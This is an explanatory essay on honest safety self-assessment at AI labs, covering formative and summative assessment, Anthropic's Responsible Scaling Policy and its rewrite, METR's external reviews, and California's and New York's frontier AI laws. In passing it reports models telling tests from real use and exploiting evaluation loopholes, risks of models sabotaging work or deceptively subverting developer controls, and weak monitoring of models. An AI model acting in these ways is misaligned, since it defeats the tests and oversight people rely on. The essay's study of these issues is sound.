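# Honest safety self-assessment at AI labs: separating improvement from judgment

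## What AI labs report about themselves, and two purposes of assessment

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model, they test whether it could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The labs mostly run these tests themselves, against their own standards, and publish their own results. Their reports are self-assessments, which are judgments that a person or an organisation makes of its own work or compliance with rules.

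There are practical reasons for leaving much of safety assessment to the labs. Their staff have access to a model before anyone else, know how they trained it, and can test it without the safeguards that outside users meet. But they also have a conflict of interest, because evidence that a model is dangerous may delay its release, oblige their company to pay for stronger security, or give a regulator grounds to act. This conflict does not prove that they report dishonestly. The labs' own record is too short to show whether self-assessments become less honest as more comes to depend on them.

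### What the labs publish

The other documents depend on the safety framework, in which a lab sets out which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Companies began to publish these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions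 for halting development, so a lab's own rules can make an unwelcome test result very expensive.

Around the framework labs produce four other kinds of self-assessment.

| Form | What the lab reports | Main readers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which capabilities it treats as dangerous, and its planned response | Regulators, researchers, its own staff | A standard to which others can hold the lab |
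| System card | How it tested a particular model, and the results | Customers, researchers, journalists | Public criticism, lost or gained business |
| Risk report | How much danger its models pose, and why it went ahead | Regulators, outside reviewers | Demands for more evidence or stronger safeguards |
| Incident report | What went wrong in a particular case | Government bodies, sometimes the public | An investigation, a penalty, a lawsuit |
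| Survey answers | Replies to questions from groups that grade labs | The graders, then the press | A better or worse published grade |

Most of this disclosure began as voluntary, and much of it still is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of these practices by law. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

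The same review reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, so these labs acted on results that went against their interest, which should temper suspicion. However, outsiders cannot tell from such cases how often a lab looked less hard and found nothing.

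### Improving the work and judging it

Education specialists distinguish two uses of a test result. Formative assessment helps people improve a piece of work while they can still change it. Summative assessment judges the work, for example with a grade, a licence or a penalty.

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the distinction between formative and summative evaluation in 1967, in an essay on evaluating school curricula that appeared in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972). A team writing a curriculum may want to know whether it teaches pupils to tell prejudice from political opinion, or whether it takes up too much classroom time. Evaluation has a formative role here, because the answers stay inside the institution and the team uses them to revise the curriculum. Later, school officials must decide whether the finished curriculum is enough better than the alternatives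 to justify the expense. Evaluation then has a summative role, and its results go to people outside the institution.

Scriven was arguing with the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who thought that evaluation helped education more while a course could still be changed than after it was on the market. Scriven refused to rank the formative role above the summative one. He cited a set of primary-school readers from the late 1950s that were successful but racist, and were driven out of schools only by a negative summative verdict. He also objected to calming nervous teachers by talking only about the constructive side of evaluation, because somebody still has to decide which books and teachers are good enough. The same objection applies to AI. If labs could keep every test result private to encourage candour, nobody outside would have grounds for stopping a dangerous release.

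The psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied Scriven's terms to students, as Bennett recounts in *Formative assessment* (2011). Bloom meant short tests that teachers and students use while learning is still under way. In a 1969 passage reproduced in MESHGuides' *From formative evaluation to formative assessment*, he accepted that teachers might grade such tests but expected them to work much better apart from grading. Two years later, Bloom and two co-authors described formative evaluation as something that student, teacher and curriculum maker "would welcome because they find it so useful", a passage quoted in the Education University of Hong Kong's *Assessment for Learning*.

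The definition of formative assessment that later writers cite most comes from Black and Wiliam's (1998) long review of classroom research, *Assessment and Classroom Learning*. It counts as formative all activities by teachers or students that produce information for adjusting the teaching and learning under way. Their shorter companion piece, *Inside the Black Box*, narrows the definition to assessment whose evidence is actually used to adapt the teaching. Under this narrower definition, a teacher who records the marks and changes nothing has not done formative assessment, even if the test was labelled formative.

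Formative and summative assessment differ in how people use the result, and the test itself may be identical. Wiliam, in *An Integrative Summary of the Research Literature*, pointed out that sorting tests into formative and summative ones leads to contradiction, since a teacher can use the same test, and even the same marks, in both ways. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, trace the habit of sorting tests to Bloom's influence and would like schools to drop it. A current reference work, *Educational Measurement* (2026), separates the two by their primary purpose but acknowledges that no single definition of formative assessment is generally accepted. Bennett reasonably cautions that good intentions don't make an unsuitable test useful, and that a teacher learns little about what to do next from a test that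 yields only a pass or a fail. The same is true of a lab when its test shows only that a model stayed below a threshold.

Robert Stake, an evaluation scholar Scriven liked to cite, said that tasting soup is formative when the cook does it and summative when the guests do. The example extends to self-assessment. A cook who tastes the soup and finds it too salty adds water. But if a restaurant guide asks the cook to score the soup and prints the score, the same cook tasting the same soup has a reason to find the salt about right.

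A dangerous-capability test serves both formative and summative purposes at an AI lab. If a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, engineers can train it to refuse such requests or filter its answers before release. The lab also compares the same result with its capability threshold, and the release date and the text of the system card depend on that comparison. Often one team takes the measurement for both purposes. Scriven advised against this arrangement. He wrote that evaluators who work closely with a project and come to share its aims easily lose their independence, so a project should, where possible, have different people make the final judgment, though the first group may help plan it.

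In later work, which Clinton and Hattie summarise, Scriven insisted that formative assessment needs the same rigour as summative assessment, because a team that changes course based on bad information will go further wrong. He also described successive levels of formative evaluation, starting with authors improving their own work, then criticism by colleagues outside the team, and finally full trials by external experts. A lab that brings in outside testers before release and fixes the problems they find is therefore still doing formative evaluation.

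Self-assessment can be very useful in the formative role. Black and Wiliam describe a project in Portugal in which 25 mathematics teachers took a 20-week course in self-assessment methods and had their pupils judge their own work, mostly every day. Among the eight- and nine-year-olds, the average gain was about twice that of a control group that spent the same time on mathematics. The teachers had also changed their teaching style in other ways, so self-assessment may not explain the whole gain. Across several reviews of such research, Wiliam found that using an assessment summatively appears to reduce how much it can support learning. If something similar happens in AI labs, attaching penalties to their reports could deprive them of some of the information they need to make models safer.

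### Three ways in which a self-assessment can go wrong

Honest self-assessment can give way to three different faults, and a study that looks for one of them will often miss the others.

Inflation, the most familiar of these, means that people rate themselves higher, on average, than an independent judge does. Loss of accuracy means that self-ratings no longer track the independent judge's, whether or not they are too high on average. Withholding covers leaving out unfavourable findings, not looking for them, and wording them so vaguely that nobody can check them.

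An example with invented numbers makes the first two easier to tell apart. Suppose a lab has made five commitments, A to E, and an outside reviewer scores the lab from 0 to 100 on how well it has kept each one. The last two columns show two sets of scores the lab might give itself.

| Commitment | Outside score | Inflated self-score | Inaccurate self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 80 |
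| B | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| E | 90 | 100 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 80 | 70 |

The inflated scores are all ten points too high, but they rank the commitments correctly, and anyone who knew about the inflation could subtract it. The inaccurate scores rank the commitments wrongly, and subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct them. Their average is exactly right, so a reader who compared only averages would call that lab perfectly honest. Yet the lab believes, or at least reports, that it is doing well on A, its worst commitment, and it would put its next effort into B and E, although E is its best.

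Researchers describe such patterns with two quantities. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. The outside scores lie 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points from their average of 70. The squares of these distances average 200, and the square root of 200 gives a standard deviation of about 14 points.

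Because studies use different scales, researchers often express a difference in standard deviations instead of points. Wiliam warns that the result depends on which pupils take part, and gives the example of a 5-point gain on a test with a standard deviation of 10. That is a gain of half a standard deviation, but it would be more than 0.8 if only the upper half of those pupils took part, because their scores lie closer together. In *The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2021) pooled 26 studies of university-level students who assessed themselves for formative purposes, and found that self-assessment raised performance by about 0.46 standard deviations. The gain was 0.66 where other people also gave the students feedback on their work, and 0.21 where nobody did. These figures concern learning, and students may learn from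 judging their own work even when they judge it badly.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means high scores in one set go with high scores in the other no more than with low ones, and −1 means one set rises in exact proportion as the other falls. The calculation uses the same distances from the average as before, but keeps their signs. For each commitment, the outside score's distance from the outside average is multiplied by the self-score's distance from the self-score average. The average of the five products is then divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together. For the inaccurate scores, the products are −200, 200, 0, 200 and −200, which cancel to give a correlation of 0. For the inflated scores, the correlation is 1, because adding ten points to every score doesn't change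 their order or spacing, so detecting both faults requires the average as well as the correlation.

A lab can escape both by withholding results. Suppose it honestly scores itself 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, then publishes every score except the 50 for A. The four published scores are true and correlate perfectly with the reviewer's, but their average has risen from 70 to 75. An outsider would have to know that A existed to notice the omission. A subtler form of withholding is weak testing. Testers can easily underestimate a model if they give it poor instructions or too little time, and METR found that only seven of the twelve safety frameworks state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. A lab without that intention could run a weak test, get a reassuring result and report it truthfully.

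A lab's self-assessment can also be inaccurate when the lab is under no pressure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Lowering the stakes would not correct errors that arise this way, because they come from faulty measurement.

### What would show that stakes are to blame

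A gap between a lab's assessment of itself and an outsider's assessment is weak evidence that stakes bias self-assessment, because people misjudge their own work even when nothing depends on it. A rise in self-scores once they count is not enough evidence either, because people may work harder when they expect to be judged and so deserve the higher scores.

To show convincingly that stakes inflate self-scores, a study needs to compare similar assessors with and without stakes, and to measure the work independently in both conditions. Suppose students give themselves 72 on average when the score is only for their own use, and their teacher, who has not seen those scores, gives them 70. When the self-score counts toward the final mark, a similar group of students give themselves 79 and the teacher gives them 73. Self-scores have risen by 7 points, but 3 of those points reflect better work.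 The other 4 are inflation that can be attributed to the stakes, since the gap between student and teacher has widened from 2 points to 6. A researcher would also compare the correlation between self-scores and teacher scores in the two conditions, to see whether accuracy fell as well.

The result is strongest if people are randomly assigned to face the stakes. If they choose for themselves, careful and careless people may end up in different groups. Comparing the same people before and after a rule change also picks up whatever else changed that year. The independent measure needs scrutiny too, because a teacher's marks can be wrong and a reviewer who has already read the self-assessment is not fully independent of it. Checking for withholding requires comparing the number of reports people chose to make with another record of what happened, such as an audit or an automatic log.

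AI labs offer almost none of this. There are few of them, they change their models and frameworks every few months, and outsiders seldom have an independent measurement of the same model under the same conditions. No one has assigned consequences to some labs' self-reports and not to others'. Schools, employers, banks, airlines and hospitals have longer experience with self-reports, both with and without consequences, and their findings apply to the labs to the extent that they come from a comparison of this kind.

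## Anthropic's safety policy and the cost of declaring a danger threshold crossed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under this policy, the company tested its own models and decided whether any had crossed a capability threshold. If one had, the company had to add costly safeguards or pause. Anthropic had therefore attached high stakes to its own assessment. In February 2026, it dropped the pause requirement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said one reason was that the old rules put pressure on the company's judgment of its models.

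### What followed from a yes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI that does AI research and development (R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Guard against misuse, and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers |
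| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Meet a higher standard, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Guard against theft as for CBRN-3, and explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models with the wrong goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least guard against theft by states |

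Anthropic quantified the last of these. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the effective scale of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year: 4.2 times from more computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements after the main training. A model would cross AI R&D-5 if it compressed two years of this growth into one, a rise of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

Anthropic's testers had to show that a model was well below each threshold, even without its safety training and with the tools a realistic attacker could use. If they could not show this for a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, received the testers' report and made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit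 Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Outside experts could comment, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

Declaring a threshold crossed had the most serious consequences for Anthropic when the required safeguards were not ready. The company could first try interim measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

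### The shortfalls that Anthropic published

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still lists four ways the company fell short of the policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy without first amending it, though the policy's wording was ambiguous. Some tests did not use basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company also had not designed its tests in one domain to confirm the sixfold margin of scale the policy called for.

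Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then relaxed some of the rules it had failed to meet, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. There were arguments for both changes, since short intervals produced rushed tests and nobody could estimate the margin with confidence. Still, Anthropic itself had written the rules, found the breaches, judged how serious they were and rewritten the rules.

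Publishing the list is evidence of the company's candour, but it was also easy, because none of the four items implied that a model had crossed a threshold. The third, weak testing, is the most serious. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but that too was its own opinion.

Anthropic made a more consequential admission in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its newest models were below CBRN-3 and activated the stronger safeguards. That same month, version 2.2 of its policy dropped the requirement that those safeguards stop theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold lay in large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the safeguards than through theft.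 Anthropic may well be right, but the change shows that a lab in this position can report a result honestly and still reduce the resulting burden by changing what the result requires.

### Karnofsky's argument about incentives

Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. On the day Anthropic released the new version, he published a long defence of the changes in his own name.

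Karnofsky's example concerns the two upper thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross them within two years. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such protection in time unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or slowed it nearly as much. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore do the company extreme damage, and he saw little public benefit in it. He described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked these capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but added, "I have felt the pressure and wish we weren't in that world."

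Karnofsky argued that a declaration of danger would do little good because there is a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high. As evidence, he cited CBRN-3. More than nine months after activating the safeguards, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that a company that paused on such grounds would look alarmist and that its competitors would carry on.

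Karnofsky thought stakes work well when the target is ambitious but achievable, and distort judgment when nobody can reach it. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons, because a public goal brought together teams that had other priorities. The company's record fits his view. Anthropic conceded CBRN-3, for which it could build the safeguards at reasonable cost, and Karnofsky felt the pressure over thresholds for which it could not. However, this evidence comes from only one company and a handful of thresholds.

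The AI R&D-4 threshold left much room for judgment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered part of what the policy would have required if the threshold had been crossed. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped AI R&D-4. When a verdict is subjective and one answer is much more burdensome than the other, an overly favorable verdict is easy to reach and hard to detect. Anthropic had been open about the subjectivity, and nobody has shown that the verdict was wrong.

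Karnofsky was defending a change he had spent a year promoting, and the incentive argument helped his case. But people seldom write that their own employer has been under enormous pressure to understate a danger, so his testimony still carries weight. He was well placed to know that the pressure existed, but less able to know whether it had swayed anyone, himself included, since people who shade a judgment often don't notice.

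### The new policy

Anthropic (2026) gave different reasons when it announced version 3. It said that the evidence on whether models had passed the thresholds was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. It did not mention the pressure on its own verdicts.

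The old policy used the same thresholds to define what would make AI safe, to assess Anthropic's models, and to make its staff build safeguards. The new policy separates these purposes. It sets out what would make AI safe in recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't. A roadmap is meant to drive the work on safeguards, and risk reports contain the assessment. Karnofsky expected this to make the reports more honest, because their writers would only need to describe the risk, whatever it was. Under the old policy, they would constantly have had to argue that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were sufficient.

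The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "ambitious yet achievable", does not treat them as hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal is an automated method of finding weaknesses that outperforms the hundreds of outside hackers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Another is a central record of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. If Anthropic falls short, the consequences are embarrassment, annoyed leaders and, Karnofsky suggested, worse performance reviews. Anthropic promises in the policy to try not to lower a goal merely because the company cannot reach it.

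By April 2026, Anthropic had marked two goals as achieved: launching its "moonshot" research projects on security, and completing an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data might improve its safeguards. It replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. It is easy to grade oneself honestly on whether a project has started, so the test of self-grading will be goals whose success is a matter of opinion.

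Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. They cover all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each report must contain the evidence, a verdict on the overall risk, and an explanation of why the benefits justify it. It must also discuss whether a model has crossed one of the recommended thresholds and whether the safeguards match. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve each report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

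Anthropic may redact a published report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, for public safety or for privacy. It must arrange an external review, public or private, whenever the trust requests one. Without such a request, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated R&D and the redactions are so heavy that an outsider could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The redactions count as too heavy if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust thinks so. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive a nearly complete text and can publish what they like except confidential information.

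About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures. The old policy had the same provision. The check does not cover whether the company's verdicts were correct, so a report published on time with the right approvals could pass and still be wrong about the danger.

The company amended the policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
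|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated R&D; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Power for the trust to request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for reports on single models |
| 3.4 | 8 July | A further change to the automated R&D threshold; unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance; public notice of every redaction |

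The July change to the R&D threshold matters because crossing that threshold is one of the two conditions that make an external review compulsory even if the trust has not requested one. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is helping to double the pace of progress. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined so much that the overall pace stayed the same, because the threshold should capture runaway acceleration.

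Anthropic would still have to delay development if it determined that a model was over this threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. The delay would last until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. The new policy has therefore reduced the incentive that Karnofsky described but not eliminated it.

### What the critics say

The most detailed outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, published by the research institute GovAI. They were at first rather negative, mainly because the policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause. They thought a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments and competitors to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model anyway.

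This objection and Karnofsky's argument describe the same tradeoff. If declaring a danger threshold crossed would be ruinous for a lab, outsiders can believe the lab when it says it has crossed the threshold, but have reason to doubt it when it says it hasn't. If the consequences are minor, the denial is easier to believe, but declaring the threshold crossed no longer obliges anyone to act. Anthropic may have made its reports more honest but less important by dropping the pause.

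Williams and Freund's other main complaint is that Anthropic judges itself. It sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact, while independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They also point out that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, despite the footnote, and that some of them now trust its new promises less. Other companies that had copied the policy might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs.

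Karnofsky conceded that nothing in the policy forces a company to write good reports, but said outsiders can compare one lab's reports with another's. He thought external review was too new, and too risky for the company, to make compulsory at once, because an unreasonable reviewer would have great credibility and Anthropic could hardly argue in public about confidential details. Even so, he thought the requirement should ideally begin at a somewhat lower level of capability than it does, and said it didn't partly because of a lack of time. His fear of an unfair reviewer is understandable, but it also gives a company a reason to prefer judging itself.

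Williams and Freund eventually took a more favourable view of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They had never thought the company was likely to pause. If it had kept the promise and then used the footnote to escape, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not follow. This is a reasonable defence of dropping the promise, but it does not address the complaint about self-grading, because Anthropic could have dropped the promise and also let others do more of the judging.

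Others were harsher. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin gave nine reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. One was the new policy, which he said abandoned the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own. Another was the separate, weaker document that the company uses to meet its legal duties. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for California's AI law and its strict filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz accepted that these were substantial sacrifices, but suspected that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that Karnofsky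 seemed to be shirking responsibility for getting governments to regulate.

### What METR found when it looked

Anthropic began to seek external reviews before its policy required them. The first accompanied a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report rated the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, as very low but not fully negligible. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

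In its first full risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Without the review, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that its argument was sound.

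The second full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covered models up to mid-July. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the report's chapter on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

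Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. So the verdict was probably correct in July, but the methods behind it might fail to detect an increase in risk as models improve.

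Anthropic left some examples from its internal report out of the public one. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the public report was more flattering than the internal one, at least on this point. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, and it did show METR the examples and let METR publish its conclusion. But someone who read only the public report could not have corrected for the omissions.

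METR had much wider access for its next assessment, which it published in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The old policy had put great pressure on this kind of judgment, which now came from an outside reviewer. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is harder for others to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers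 were unsure how to put it together.

METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties did not make its reviewers very lenient, though nobody can tell what stricter reviewers would have found.

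### Whether reports became more candid after the rewrite

If the pause had been suppressing bad news, more of it should have appeared once the pause was gone, and some did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) recounts that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings in August, though neither went above "low". The misalignment rating rose from "very low". The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons rose because Anthropic had discovered a gap in some of its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further failures that the company discussed in its August report, including AI agents with access to sensitive resources that had run unrestricted and unmonitored.

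These disclosures fit Karnofsky's prediction, but they fit other explanations equally well. Anthropic's models were more capable in July than in February, so the risk may have risen. The company also knew that outsiders would read the full text. The February report, whose verdict of very low risk METR found poorly supported, also came out under the new rules, so the end of the pause cannot explain the higher ratings in August. Anthropic could not have reported a gap in its filters that it had not found, whatever the stakes.

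A proper test would have needed an outside judge under both the old policy and the new one. If METR had assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against AI R&D-4 in February, with the same evidence as Anthropic and without knowing Anthropic's answer, the gap between the two verdicts would have been a first measure of inflation under the old policy. Similar comparisons under the new policy could have shown whether the gap narrowed. Nobody made these comparisons, and the old threshold no longer exists. The only evidence from the period when the stakes were high is an insider's statement that the pressure was real and his belief that the company withstood it.

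In 2026 the stakes of declaring a danger threshold crossed fell in some ways but rose in others. By late October Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing, which gives investors a reason to study its risk reports. Anthropic can amend its own policy when the consequences of a declaration become too heavy, but it cannot amend the consequences that investors, courts and legislators impose.

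## Laws that hold labs to their own safety frameworks

In 2025, California and New York passed laws that make a lab's published safety framework legally binding, and a European code of practice has a similar effect. The lab still writes most of the rules and is the first to judge whether it has followed them, but a government can now fine it for breaking them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for lab staff.

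A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages four kinds of catastrophic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by autonomous AI, serious crimes such as murder or theft that an AI commits on its own, and AI that evades human control. It must also cover other topics, including how the company protects its model weights. The statute sets the topics, but the developer decides most of what the framework says about them. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

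Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day rule covers deaths or injuries from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, access to model weights that leads to death or injury, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls, except during tests designed to provoke deception. Legislators narrowed this list late in the process by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

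SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Late amendments exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption is sensible for self-assessment, because a lab can test a model carefully and still honestly but wrongly conclude that it is safe. A lab that hardly tested the model would have more trouble calling the same conclusion reasonable. But the rule does little to prevent vague statements, since they are seldom false.

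The public sees the framework and a report on each new model, though developers may redact sensitive information. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts incident reports from public-records requests. This protects labs from publicity, but the statute does not guarantee that the attorney general will never use a lab's report against it.

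Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 forbids labs to retaliate against California staff who work on risk and report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the company's response. Late amendments excluded contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaint that too few people qualify for protection.

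Older labour law protects any California employee who reports a reasonable belief that their employer is breaking a statute, and a lab that breaks its own framework now does so. An employee outside the risk team is therefore more clearly protected when reporting a broken promise than when reporting a danger the lab made no promises about. A vague framework gives employees fewer violations to report.

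### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect at the start of 2027. It closely resembles SB 53, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

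New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that New York's original bill required them, and that California legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists alongside the New York and California laws.

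The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show in other ways that it complies and may face more requests for information.

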